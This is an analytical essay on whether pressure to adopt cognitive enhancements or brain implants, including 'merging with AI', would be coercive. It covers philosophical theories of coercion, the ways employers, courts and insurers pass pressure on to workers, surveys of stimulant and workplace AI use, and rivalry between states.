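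Vincent and Jane, in *Put down the smart drugs*, describe how an optional drug became normal among classical musicians. In the late 1970s a few performers began taking beta blockers, a heart medicine, to control crippling stage fright. More followed, though nobody planned it, and others now wonder whether they need the drug to compete with those who take it. Vincent and Jane fear that cognitive enhancement will become normal in the same way, until people who refuse it have to justify themselves. Courts can add to such pressure. Pasquale cites a case in which a court in effect required an injured person to have back surgery before a claim for damages could go forward.

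A safe enhancer would remove Erler's main reason for protecting people from the pressure. It would also remove what Vincent and Jane see as the main obstacle to the new normal, since they think only doubts about safety and effectiveness now stand in the way. In a later article, *The rise of cognitive enhancers is a mass social experiment* (2015), they write that people are already part of an experiment they never signed up for, with "no easy way to opt out". They propose that people hold back from even safe and effective enhancers. Erler doubts that enough people would do so, and the earlier job example supports that doubt.

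Douglas describes two ways one person's voluntary enhancement could lead to the coercion of others. One is competitive pressure, which Douglas says might count as a soft form of coercion. The other is that voluntary use may weaken conventions against enhancement until a government feels free to make it compulsory. Douglas cites primary education as a precedent, since states made it compulsory partly because they believed it raised productivity.

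This second possibility is awkward for Erler, who tolerates the pressure but condemns the compulsion it could lead to. Compulsory schooling is weak evidence that it would, because it is only one precedent and is very different from compulsory brain surgery. But the case for merging could make a mandate easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* cites vaccination to show that coercion is justified at least sometimes, and raises the question of whether it could be justified for enhancement that isn't meant to prevent harm. Musk and Altman present merging as protection against harm, so a government that believed them might see people who declined much as health authorities see people who refuse vaccines.

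Douglas does not conclude that governments should discourage all enhancement. He rejects the "conclusive reasons view", on which the reasons against enhancement are so plainly decisive that nobody needs to weigh them against the benefits. Harm to others supports this view better than complaints that enhancement is unnatural, but a rule against every policy that carries a serious risk would be useless, because restricting enhancement carries serious risks too, such as failing to solve climate change in time. Advocates of merging with AI would add the risk of losing control to it.

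### What people who decline were entitled to

Philosophers usually explain coercion through threats, and a threat must be to make someone worse off than some baseline. In a 1969 article, Robert Nozick considered a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since the slave can only gain, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick resolved such conflicts by using the baseline that the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

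Alan Wertheimer later proposed a two-part test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* treats as the standard starting point. A proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second part resembles Erler's question about acceptable alternatives. The first depends on what the person was entitled to beforehand.

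Suppose an employer tells an applicant that the job requires an implant. When implants are rare, people without them normally get hired, so the requirement looks like a threat compared with what normally happens. Thirty years later, when employers routinely turn such people away, the requirement is only an offer by the same standard. Judged this way, the requirement would stop counting as coercion just as the pressure to get an implant became strongest.

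A moral baseline doesn't shift in this way, but someone has to specify what it contains. An applicant usually has no right to a particular job, so an employer who requires an implant is making an offer, though one the applicant may dislike. An employee whose contract says nothing about surgery has a better claim to keep the job, so telling that employee to get an implant or leave is a threat. If people are also entitled to earn a living without brain surgery, a labour market in which every employer demanded implants would leave applicants worse off than they ought to be, even if no single employer owed them a job.

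Indirect pressure is harder to classify because nobody makes a proposal about implants. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion must come from a person or group, not from circumstances alone. A rival who gets an implant hasn't threatened anyone, and neither has an employer who picks the faster worker. On Wertheimer's test, they coerce the person who declined only if they threaten to withhold something they owe that person. Erler assumes that nobody owes other people protection from better competitors. Vincent and Jane write that nobody should have to enhance themselves just to do their job, which implies that workers are owed some such protection. Calling the pressure coercion can't settle this disagreement, because on Wertheimer's test whether it is coercion depends on what workers are owed.

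Some theorists define coercion without reference to rights, but such a definition can be too broad. *Are Markets Coercive?* criticises the view, which goes back to the legal scholar Robert Hale, that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. By the same logic, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Under such a broad definition, enhanced workers might coerce people who decline enhancement, but a ban to protect those who decline would also coerce everyone who wanted an implant.

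The entitlements therefore need a direct argument. A right to keep the same chance of a job after one's rivals improve is hard to defend, because it would also let workers object to rivals who studied. Rights to refuse surgery, to have enough to live on and to keep an equal vote are much easier to defend, because people do not ordinarily have to earn these things by outperforming anyone.

Zimmerman, by contrast, argues in *Coercive Wage Offers* that offers can coerce too. A destitute person on an island might accept work for a pittance from an employer who has stopped anyone from building boats. The wage is better than nothing, but the employer has blocked a better option. One could say something similar about merging, given Altman's part in both OpenAI and Merge Labs. If AI developers help create the danger that implants are supposed to relieve, they are not quite like a doctor offering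 a cure. The parallel is imperfect, because other developers might create the same danger if OpenAI stopped.

### What "voluntary" would have to mean

A choice can also be non-voluntary when nobody has coerced the chooser. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues against defining voluntariness by whether anyone has violated the chooser's rights, and proposes instead that people act non-voluntarily when they do something because they have no acceptable alternative. On this view, a worker who got an implant only to avoid destitution would not have chosen it voluntarily, even if every employer and rival had behaved properly. A worker in the same position who got the implant because they wanted it for its own sake would have chosen it voluntarily. Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, discusses a related complaint that doesn't require a coercer either. The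 philosopher Waheed Hussain objects that markets draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement.

The case for merging includes a warning that anyone who falls far behind will lose control of their future. Few people would find that acceptable. If merging freely requires an acceptable alternative, and not just the absence of threats, the warning conflicts with the case it is meant to support, because the better founded it is, the more people will merge because they are afraid to refuse.

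An advocate of merging could reply that a patient with a burst appendix also has no acceptable alternative to surgery, yet still gives valid consent. This is a good reply to the charge that merging under pressure must be wrong. But nobody would call an emergency appendectomy optional. If merging is like that, advocates should defend it as a necessity and stop calling it optional.

Merging would be voluntary in the fuller sense only if people who declined had an income that did not depend on outperforming augmented people, public services they could use without an implant, and votes and legal rights that still had some effect. They wouldn't need an equal chance at every job. People who had already merged would need the same security if they refused an upgrade or wanted the device removed. These protections would have to last even after most people had merged, when those who declined might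 be a small minority with little economic power to defend them.

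## How employers pass the pressure on to workers

Employers decide whom to hire, how much work to expect and whom to promote, so most of the pressure to enhance would reach workers through them. Some of it would be direct coercion, but more would probably be indirect, because an employer can get much the same result by rewarding output. Clients, courts and insurers can also add pressure.

### Job requirements

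The simplest method is to write enhancement into the job description. In *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026) warn that using wearable devices that measure or alter brain activity could become a specific job requirement. They expect employers to see good reason to press workers, openly or covertly, to raise their mental capacity. An applicant who refuses does not get the job, and an existing employee who refuses may lose seniority and a pension as well as the job.

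No employer requires staff to take caffeine, as Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014) point out in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, but this is a poor guide to how employers would treat other enhancers, since most workers take caffeine anyway. The paper also quotes surgeons who wonder whether hospitals that already require handwashing might one day require stimulants. Maslen and colleagues think requiring a drug could be legitimate in jobs where lives are at stake, if it were very safe and effective.

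An employer can also ask about enhancement without requiring it. In *Ethical Analysis on the Application of Neurotechnology for Human Augmentation*, Hossain and Ahmed (2020) assume that devices always work. They predict that managers who see augmented staff perform better will come to prefer them and start asking applicants whether they are augmented. An applicant who answers no and is rejected can't easily show that the answer was the reason. Refusing to answer may not help, because once augmented applicants advertise their augmentation, employers can take silence to mean no.

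### Targets and promotion

Suppose ten people in an insurance office each process 40 claims a day. Six of them start using a device that lets them process 50. The average rises to 46, and the manager, who may know nothing about the device, makes 46 the new target. The four who declined the device still process 40 claims a day, but that is now six too few. To meet the target, they would have to add more than an hour to an eight-hour day. If they give in and use the device too, the average rises to 50 and everyone does more work, possibly for the same pay.

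Staffing levels can have the same effect. In *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors*, Beyer, Staunton and Moodley (2014) note that a private hospital could profit from having fewer doctors work longer on-call shifts, which would give its managers a reason to press doctors to take stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), an attention-deficit drug. A doctor who declined would have to work a rota designed for people on stimulants.

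Brain monitoring would let employers set terms more precisely. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf mention contracts that would base working hours on measured mental workload. This could protect people who tire quickly if their salary is fixed, but it would cut their earnings if pay is tied to output. The legal scholar Allan McCay imagines law firms replacing billable hours with "billable attention" in *Neurotechnology, law and the legal profession* (2022), a report for the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales. If a device recorded 45 attentive minutes in an hour for one solicitor and 55 for an enhanced colleague, the firm could bill over a fifth more for the colleague's hour.

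Promotion puts pressure on people even if the device is officially optional. McCay, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers of the future "could face pressure to upgrade brains"*, suggests that some lawyers might "opt for an upgrade" to make partner more quickly, especially if colleagues were doing so or clients wanted faster work. The firm needs no policy on enhancement, because it can promote whoever gets through the most work. The lawyer who declines sees younger colleagues move ahead over several years and may never have a specific decision to challenge. *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects*, a study of brain stimulation and everyday stress, compares such expectations to workplace cultures of long hours and heavy drinking with clients, which are harder to regulate by law than an explicit rule.

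### Negligence and professional duty

Professionals might also face legal pressure. LawNext's *Neurotechnologically augmented lawyers* (2022) raises the possibility that a lawyer who doesn't augment could one day be negligent. The most detailed work on this question concerns surgeons. Goold and Maslen (2014), in *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, ask whether a surgeon who makes a mistake because of tiredness could be liable for not taking modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that helps people stay awake.

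To win a negligence case, an injured patient must show that the surgeon owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard expected of a reasonable surgeon, and thereby caused the injury. Surgeons clearly owe this duty, so the first dispute is over whether meeting the standard could ever include taking a drug. The strongest case is an emergency in which the surgeon is exhausted, nobody can take over, there is no time for a nap, and a safe drug is known to work. In *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014) note that Goold and Maslen accept that a duty to take the drug might arise in those conditions.

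Otherwise, Goold and Maslen think a legal duty to take enhancers is highly unlikely. They doubt that current drugs work well enough, and the drugs may have harmful side effects. People also have a strong right to refuse medication. English courts are more reluctant to impose liability for failing to act than for doing harm, and they generally accept what a doctor did if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. A surgeon who refuses modafinil is therefore fairly safe from liability as long as many colleagues also refuse it, but less safe as more of them start taking it.

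In a second article, *Obliging surgeons to enhance* (2014), Goold and Maslen argue that causation is a further obstacle. Even if the patient can prove that tiredness led to the mistake, it is very hard to prove that the drug would have prevented it. Suppose tired surgeons injure 20 patients in every 1,000 operations, and the drug would reduce that to 15. The drug would have spared 5 of the 20, so the chance that it would have spared any particular one of them is only 25%. A civil court normally asks whether something is more likely than not, so the claim fails. The claim could succeed on statistics alone only if the drug would prevent more than half of the injuries. No existing enhancer comes close to that, but an implant powerful enough to satisfy advocates of merging might achieve it.

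Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect the law to change if enhancers improve. Surgeons had no duty to disinfect their hands with carbolic acid when its benefits were unproven, but they acquired that duty once antiseptics were known to be cheap, safe and effective. Courts have also expected drivers with epilepsy to take medication that affects the brain, to protect other road users. In 2009 the health authority in Queensland, Australia, suggested that tired surgeons could take up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, about five or six cups of coffee. It preferred caffeine to modafinil because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get, though both of those things could change.

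The comparison with epilepsy supports only a limited duty, because a driver who doesn't want the medication can stop driving. A court could similarly hold that an exhausted surgeon should not have operated, without holding that the surgeon should have taken a pill. The hospital has responsibilities too, and North West NHS Consultant OH Physicians' *Consensus document on fatigue risk management* (2025) describes managing staff fatigue as a legal duty. But if enhancement became part of the ordinary standard of care, surgeons would probably learn of it from hospital lawyers or a professional guideline, and those who refused would risk being sued or having to leave the profession.

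### Insurers

Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf warn that insurers, like employers, may discriminate against workers who refuse enhancement. An insurer could act on much weaker evidence than a court. In the surgical example, the drug prevents a quarter of the injuries, which is too few to prove that it would have saved a particular patient. But a company that insures thousands of surgeons only needs to know that those who take the drug cause fewer claims on average. It could then charge those surgeons less, even if no court had ever recognised a duty to enhance.

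A surgeon who declined the enhancer would have to say so on an insurance form and would be charged a higher premium. If the hospital paid the premium, its managers would have a reason to prefer surgeons who used the enhancer. If insurers withdrew cover altogether, surgeons who declined could not work in the many countries that require doctors to be insured. Before doing either, insurers would need reliable data from real operating theatres, and they would have to count any accidents and illnesses that the enhancer caused.

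### Monitoring devices that start to enhance

Workers may already be wearing a device by the time it can enhance them. According to The Law Society, some companies already use neurotechnology to monitor workers' attention. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf describe a portable scanner that shines near-infrared light through the scalp to track oxygen in the blood, which indicates how hard parts of the brain are working. Researchers who used it on coal miners found significant differences in cognitive ability before and after a shift. Other devices stimulate the brain with weak currents or magnetic fields. In one study, magnetic stimulation reduced mental fatigue in nurses who had just worked a night shift.

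When the two kinds of device are combined, the scanner finds the area to target, the stimulator acts on it, and the scanner checks the result. This repeats until the brain is working as efficiently as possible, judged by task performance relative to mental effort. The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments, but a company could introduce such a system in stages. A mine might first issue headsets that prompt tired workers to take a break, then a later model that stimulates them so that they can carry on. Miners who turned off the stimulation would still need their breaks, and the headset would record every one. If safety rules forbade anyone to work without a headset, and the new model didn't allow the stimulation to be turned off, workers who had agreed to a safety device, perhaps for good reasons, would have to accept stimulation or give up the job.

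### Competition between firms

A considerate employer could refuse to use any of these methods but would still have to compete with employers who used them. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a transport company that pressures its drivers to take drugs for wakefulness and concentration. Its lorries make fewer stops and cover more distance, so it earns more than its competitors. The competitors must then adopt the same policy or risk going out of business.

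Invented figures can illustrate how little choice competing firms have. Suppose a lorry and driver cost €600 a day and fuel costs €0.50 per kilometre. A driver who covers 600 km costs the firm €1.50 per kilometre, while one who takes the drug and covers 800 km costs €1.25. If hauliers have been charging €1.55, the firm using the drug can cut its price to €1.40 and still triple its profit from 5 cents per kilometre to 15. A rival that matches the price without using the drug loses 10 cents per kilometre. Once most firms use the drug, competition might push the price down to €1.30. Their profit is then back to 5 cents per kilometre, but customers pay less for freight and drivers work longer days. An employer who still refuses to have drivers take the drug loses €120 per lorry every day.

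Small profits made Haugen doubt whether ordinary business resembles doping, but in haulage they would make the pressure worse. Firms copy the policy to avoid losses, which a firm with a thin margin cannot absorb for long. A haulier might survive by finding customers who will pay extra for drivers who don't take drugs. Otherwise the remedy has to cover the whole industry. Limits on driving hours would remove much of the advantage if authorities enforced them. Beyer and colleagues propose a tax on companies whose employees use enhancers. In this example, the tax would have to be €200 per lorry per day to cancel the saving.

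### What holds employers back

Employers who require a drug or device may have to pay for the harm it does, which is a serious risk with current drugs. Beyer and colleagues report that sleep-deprived people who took methylphenidate overestimated their performance, while their attention improved only modestly. A driver in that state might feel fit to continue and then cause a crash, and the victims could sue the company.

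Liability probably discourages employers from explicitly demanding enhancement more than it discourages them from setting high targets. A company that orders its drivers to take a pill creates evidence against itself, whereas one that sets a demanding schedule can say that the drivers chose to take the pill. The threat of lawsuits could therefore lead employers to replace direct pressure with indirect pressure. Workers who enhance on their own initiative may face little risk of criminal liability. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* explains that in Germany a physician who takes an enhancer to work better is not normally liable for a negligence offence if a patient is harmed, because the physician expected the drug to help.

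Workers in short supply can more easily refuse enhancement. A hospital that can't fill its posts has little to gain by rejecting good surgeons who don't want implants. But Hossain and Ahmed see the shortage of doctors as a reason to augment them, so that each can treat more patients. If that worked, it would reduce the shortage and weaken the bargaining power of doctors who declined.

Unions could negotiate targets that people can meet without enhancement, or a ban on employers asking workers whether they are enhanced. An agreement with only one haulier might help bankrupt it, so the union would need an agreement covering the whole industry, and foreign competitors would still be a problem. The union would also have to act early, because members who had already paid for an enhancement might not vote for rules that took away its advantage.

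### Automation as an alternative to enhancing workers

An employer who wants more output can also replace the worker with autonomous AI, which does a whole task without waiting for a person. Suppose a self-driving lorry costs €900 a day before fuel and covers 1,500 km a day because it doesn't need to rest. With fuel, it costs €1.10 per kilometre, compared with €1.25 for the driver on the drug. The haulier then has no reason to keep drivers awake, so the pressure to enhance disappears along with the jobs. Drivers who declined the drug are no better off than those who took it.

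Software can also help workers without replacing them. *Surgery is Thinking*, a 2026 article on AI in the operating theatre, discusses a surgeon who misreads a patient's anatomy and injures the bile duct. The surgeon might have breached the standard of care if AI that could have improved the decision was available and a reasonable surgeon would have used it. A surgeon can meet this duty without accepting an implant. Employers may also prefer software to implants, since they can buy one system for all their staff and replace it when something better comes out. Implants for healthy people are probably many years away, so AI may take over much of the work that employers would otherwise have wanted enhanced people to do.

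Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf nevertheless expect some workers to feel compelled to enhance in order to compete with robots and AI. Enhancing for this reason makes sense only while an enhanced worker can match the machine's price. To compete with the self-driving lorry, the driver on the drug would have to save the company another €120 a day, most likely by accepting lower pay. Each time AI became cheaper, the driver would need to take another pay cut, until the job was no longer worth having, with or without the drug.

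The pressure could last longer in jobs that AI changes but does not eliminate. If one person supervises twenty self-driving lorries, a lapse of attention can affect all twenty, so the employer has more reason to want that person enhanced. Many former drivers would also be competing for a smaller number of jobs.

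## What existing enhancers and workplace AI show about refusing

No implant yet makes healthy people better at their jobs, so nobody knows how employers and colleagues would treat someone who turned one down. But people already face milder versions of this choice. Some students and professionals take prescription stimulants hoping to work better, and many employers want their staff to use AI tools. Researchers have asked both groups about the pressure they feel, and pollsters have asked the public what it expects from brain chips.

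### Stimulants and their effects

Healthy people who take drugs to concentrate or stay awake mostly use methylphenidate, modafinil or amphetamine salts such as Adderall. Most studies of how many people do this cover students. Tomažič and Kovačič Čelofiga (2019), in *Ethical aspects of the abuse of pharmaceutical enhancements by healthy people*, note that researchers had not yet comprehensively studied surgeons, pilots, academics or drivers, and that employees' motives "can only be guessed".

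The student figures have problems too. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reviews 40 studies of what people outside academic ethics think of these drugs. In one, Ott and Biller-Andorno found 108 users among about 1,800 Swiss students, or 6%, but the students were not a random sample. In another survey, about half of 379 Swiss general practitioners and psychiatrists had received requests for drugs of this kind, but only 15% would without any doubt prescribe one to a student who wanted to stay awake and study.

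The measured benefits of enhancement drugs are modest. Maslen and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate improved healthy people's long-term memory, especially when some time passed between learning and recall. It did not significantly improve their attention, although many users take it for that purpose. A review of more than fifty experiments on amphetamine and methylphenidate found that the drugs helped learning only when the test came more than an hour after study. Modafinil clearly helps people who have missed sleep. In rested people it improves performance on some tasks, often makes no difference and occasionally worsens performance. These were mostly short laboratory studies, and Erler adds that there is little evidence that stimulants keep working when healthy people take them regularly.

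A rested student who declines a stimulant probably gives up very little, but a surgeon at the end of a night shift may give up more. Pressure to take stimulants should therefore be strongest among tired professionals, the group researchers know least about.

### Whether students feel pressed to take them

Few students say, when asked directly, that other people's drug use would influence them. Schelle and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of 1,547 German school and university students said they would take enhancers if others did. Among 6,275 Swiss students, fewer than 3% thought other people's use would justify their own, while over 66% thought better learning would.

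Sattler and colleagues used a less direct method and got a different result. They described imaginary situations to 1,852 German students and varied the details. The students were less willing to take a drug when no fellow student took it than when half or all of them did. People may underestimate how much others affect them. Or, as Schelle and colleagues suggest, the students may have thought it unfair to be the only one with access. A later study by Sattler's group found that encouragement didn't make students more willing, but disapproval made them less willing. Disapproval is common, since 60% of 372 American students in another survey thought the drugs gave users an unfair advantage. This disapproval probably gives some protection to students who decline.

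Schelle and colleagues also speculate that students worry about other people performing better, whether or not a drug is the reason. This would explain why so few students report pressure from drugs that barely improve performance.

People express more concern in discussion groups. Forlini and Racine spoke to 65 Canadian students, parents and healthcare providers, who agreed that taking enhancers should be a personal choice but thought that competition could influence it. The healthcare providers admitted that students who abstained might be at a disadvantage, and parents feared that the drugs would become a new standard. In the Netherlands, 38 people in five focus groups named peer pressure and employers' demands as major worries about enhancement in general. These groups are too small to show how common such worries are.

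Few students think anyone ought to take the drugs. A separate survey by Maslen and others asked 80 students whether people in highly responsible jobs, such as pilots and doctors, might have a moral duty to enhance their performance. (The review's text places the students in the UK, but its summary table lists them under Germany.) One agreed, and 44% completely disagreed. Two German surveys asked whether people in such jobs should use enhancers at all, and only 26% of 1,026 students approved in one and about 20% of 1,547 in the other. These opinions concern weak drugs with side effects, and students might answer differently as passengers or patients if a drug reliably prevented accidents.

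### Study drugs in New York

*Why Prohibit Study Drugs?* (Petersen and Petersen, 2019) examines whether students feel coerced into using stimulants. It draws on five months of interviews and observation in New York City in 2013, with 20 students from three universities. All 20 said that using stimulants was a personal choice and not really wrong. None worried about the law, although possession without a prescription can bring up to a year in prison. One student asked around to see how many pills he could get, and within a few days had more than he could use.

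Petersen and Petersen conclude that the students faced social pressure but no direct threats. They rely partly on students' comparison of the drugs to a fast computer, which they take to imply that a student without either would fall behind. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since people also buy fast computers to finish work sooner. The fieldwork also concentrated on students who used stimulants, so it provides little evidence about those who declined.

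They argue that legalising the drugs would not in itself coerce anyone, because the government would be making no threat, whereas the present ban does threaten people who want to use them. They accept that legal drugs might add to the pressure to perform, but think this pressure may come more from long hours and the cost of healthcare and education. Their fieldwork gives a more practical reason to doubt the ban, which students ignore and police rarely enforce. It does little for students who decline the drugs, because they still compete with users.

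### Pressure from a false belief

Erler gives an example of how belief in an enhancer can create pressure to use it even if it doesn't work. Students might feel pressed to take stimulants because most of them wrongly think the drugs improve grades. The example may be close to the truth, since Schelle and colleagues report that both users and non-users overestimate the drugs' effects.

Erler's remedy is a large information campaign about how little the drugs help and what risks they carry. The Dutch focus groups offer some support for this, because fewer participants would consider taking methylphenidate after learning more about its effects and risks. But the remedy works only while people overestimate the benefits. If an implant made people much better at their jobs, accurate information would increase the pressure to get one.

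### What the public expects of brain chips

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. It asked them to imagine a brain chip that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 20% of Americans would want the chip for themselves and 78% would not. Only 13% thought its widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad.

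Sixty percent of respondents thought that if brain chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to get one. Since 78% would not want the chip, at least 38% must have expected this pressure and not wanted the chip. Fifty-seven percent expected the chips to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans, and 10% expected them to narrow it.

Pew had asked similar questions in 2016. UPI (2016) reports that 69% of 4,726 adults were worried about brain chips and 34% were enthusiastic, so a few were both. About two-thirds did not want one. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 73% thought inequality would increase because only the wealthy could get the chips at first. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that opposition grew.

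Some of the opposition might fade if the technology improved. In the 2021 survey, 59% said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said so if no surgery was needed. But 63% said the chips would be meddling with nature and would cross a line, as did 81% of highly religious people. That objection doesn't depend on the design, so people who hold it would probably still decline a safe, cheap device.

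Respondents were also wary of implants that would let people search the internet by thought, which is closer to merging with AI. Only 25% favoured them, and 42% opposed them. But respondents gave all these answers before ChatGPT existed and when none of their colleagues had a brain chip, so the answers are weak evidence of what they would do after losing promotions to colleagues who had one.

### AI tools at work

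Chatbots and coding assistants don't act on the brain as neural enhancements do, but they can raise a worker's output, and some employers clearly want staff to use them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, reports that Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, has called AI use a baseline expectation. Amazon has urged its software engineers to adopt AI when it is useful. An expectation like Shopify's becomes direct coercion if the company penalises people who don't meet it, while Amazon's request leaves engineers some room to judge for themselves. But CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that most companies still had no official AI policy.

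AI use at work has spread gradually. Gallup found that 21% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2023, and 40% did two years later (*AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*). The share was 45% in August 2025, when Gallup surveyed 23,068 workers for Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that it had reached 53% by the third quarter of 2026. Daily use had doubled since the second quarter of 2025, to 16%, but nearly half of employees still used AI rarely or never. CNBC and SurveyMonkey put daily use much higher, at three in ten workers, so the exact level is uncertain.

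Many workers who use generative AI also use it only a little. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, cites a national tracker that found 45.2% of employed adults using generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but for only 6.3% of all working hours. The tracker estimated that this saved 2.2% of all working hours, or about two hours per user in a 40-hour week if users work average hours.

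A small group of workers saves far more time with AI than the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of those with jobs, 55% did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week. This 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

Someone who saves eight hours in a 40-hour week could do 25% more work in the same time, the same gain the device gave clerks in the earlier insurance example. In that example, 60% of clerks used the device, and the new target put pressure on the rest. If only 9% had used it, the average would have risen from 40 claims a day to 40.9, and a clerk who declined would barely have noticed.

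AI use varies by job, though. In August 2025, Kemp found that 76% of employees in technology and information systems used AI, and Lazer and colleagues found that the time saved rose steeply with education, income and seniority. A programmer who refuses AI may already be in the position of those four clerks, while a nurse or a bus driver may be under no pressure.

### Workers who refuse AI

Many workers don't use the AI tools their employers provide. Fortune (2026) reports that 46% of these workers say they prefer to keep working as they do now. About four in ten cite ethical opposition, worries about data privacy or doubts that AI could help, and about a quarter tried AI at work and didn't find it useful. Others refuse only in part. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but avoids it for things she already does well.

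A few workers have asked for a formal right to refuse AI. Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist in North Carolina, obtained a religious exemption from using it in May 2026. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, obtained one in September based on his Humanist beliefs. Durman told Osmonbekov that handing decisions to AI would make him less able to act on those beliefs. The university didn't require AI, but colleagues and managers kept suggesting ways to use it, and he wanted an exemption before the suggestions became a requirement.

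Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, calls the legal significance of these stories "a bit hyped up", because both employers agreed to the requests and no court had to rule. The stories are also poor evidence of what usually happens to people who refuse. Both workers could appeal to a belief that American law protects, and Durman's employer gave up very little by agreeing. Someone who simply dislikes AI and works at a company that has built its work around it could not expect the same treatment.

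Many workers fear that avoiding AI will hurt their careers. Osmonbekov cites a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association in which 37% worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *43% of Workers Say Their AI Skills Are Behind What They Need* reports that 35% were very or somewhat worried that a lack of AI skills could hurt their job security. Some felt pressure to improve those skills outside working hours. In both surveys, most workers were not especially worried.

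It is harder to tell whether refusing AI lowers anyone's pay or chances of being hired. JFF (2026), an American jobs and training organisation, found that workers' answers reflected the lack of any clear, large-scale effect of AI on the labour market. Women were less interested than men in using AI more, and JFF thinks this may put them at risk of being left behind. People who use AI are more likely to have had good jobs already, as Jones (2026) points out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, so simply comparing the pay of users and non-users would not settle the matter.

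Suppose good jobs pay $90,000 a year and other jobs pay $40,000, whether or not the worker uses AI. If 60% of AI users and 30% of non-users have good jobs, users earn $70,000 on average and non-users $55,000. Refusing AI would then appear to cost $15,000 a year, even though it cost nothing. A fair test would follow people who started in the same job at the same pay, and compare those who took up AI with those who refused.

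### From pills and software to implants

Most people who refuse stimulants or AI tools seem to manage, as expected, since neither has yet given most users a large advantage. We can infer little from this about refusing an implant as powerful as Musk wants. The stimulant studies are especially weak evidence because students who feel little pressure to take a drug that hardly works might still feel a great deal of pressure to accept a device that works. The experience with AI is more informative because the tools keep improving, so data from the next few years may show whether pressure on people who refuse them grows too.

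Because of when they were taken, the surveys may also understate how much refusing AI will eventually disadvantage workers. In the earlier example of ten people applying for one job, declining enhancement became a greater disadvantage as more rivals enhanced. Workers who refuse AI today mostly compete with people who use it occasionally. They might fare much worse if nearly everyone around them depended on it all day.

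People can also stop using an AI tool if it disappoints them, and a worker who waits a year to start can usually catch up, which makes it easier to decline at first. Fear of a permanent mistake would probably make people slower to accept an implant, so implants might spread even more gradually than AI tools have. But those who accepted one would have paid for the surgery and might be unable to reverse it, so the number of augmented rivals would rarely fall. If young brains adapt better to implants, someone who had waited might also find it too late to catch up.

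Pills and software can also be hard to give up. Maslen and colleagues cite an estimate that almost one in twenty people who use prescription stimulants without a medical reason meet the criteria for dependence or abuse. A programmer who has let AI write all their code for five years can stop using it at any time, but may no longer be able to do the job without it. In a survey of 1,000 American workers described in Tarre's *US workers fear AI dependence more than job losses* (2026), 74% were more concerned about becoming too dependent on AI than about being slow to adopt it.

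Pisone's partial refusal would also be harder with an implant. She can decide task by task whether to open the software. A person with an implant might be able to switch it off, but would still have had the operation, and an employer who knew about the device could expect them to use it.

AI tools also give people who decline implants an alternative. A lawyer without an implant could use the same AI as an augmented colleague, through a screen and keyboard, and would miss only what the direct connection added. If typing and reading took up a small part of the working day, the implant might give the colleague little advantage. Refusing it would then disadvantage the lawyer much less than refusing AI altogether, and the people under most pressure would be those who objected to both.

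## Rivalry between states and the position of soldiers

A government that thought an enhancement race among workers was harmful could ban implants or tax firms whose staff used them, and its courts would enforce the rule. But if its officials suspect that another country is enhancing its soldiers or scientists, no comparable authority can order that country to stop, and the officials may never find out whether they were right. Musk and Altman worry about humans falling behind AI, but a government could share that worry and still care most about which country's people merged with AI first.

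### Secrecy and the fear of a rival's lead

Two states can sign a treaty against enhancement, but each has to detect and punish the other's cheating. Implants are harder to detect than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because they are hidden inside the skull. A laboratory that makes implants for paralysed patients can also make them for pilots, and armies are unlikely to let foreign doctors scan their special forces.

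Under these conditions, a race can start even if neither side wants an advantage. Suppose two governments each value joint restraint at 50 and racing alone at 45, because they would rather spend the money on something else. If both race, each gets 35, and a government that holds back while the other races gets 20. A government that is sure of its rival's restraint will also hold back, but if it sees more than a one in four chance that the rival is racing in secret, it does better by racing. (At exactly one in four, either choice is worth 42.5 on average.) Unlike the job applicants, who each stood to gain from getting ahead, these governments race only because neither can rule out that the other has started.

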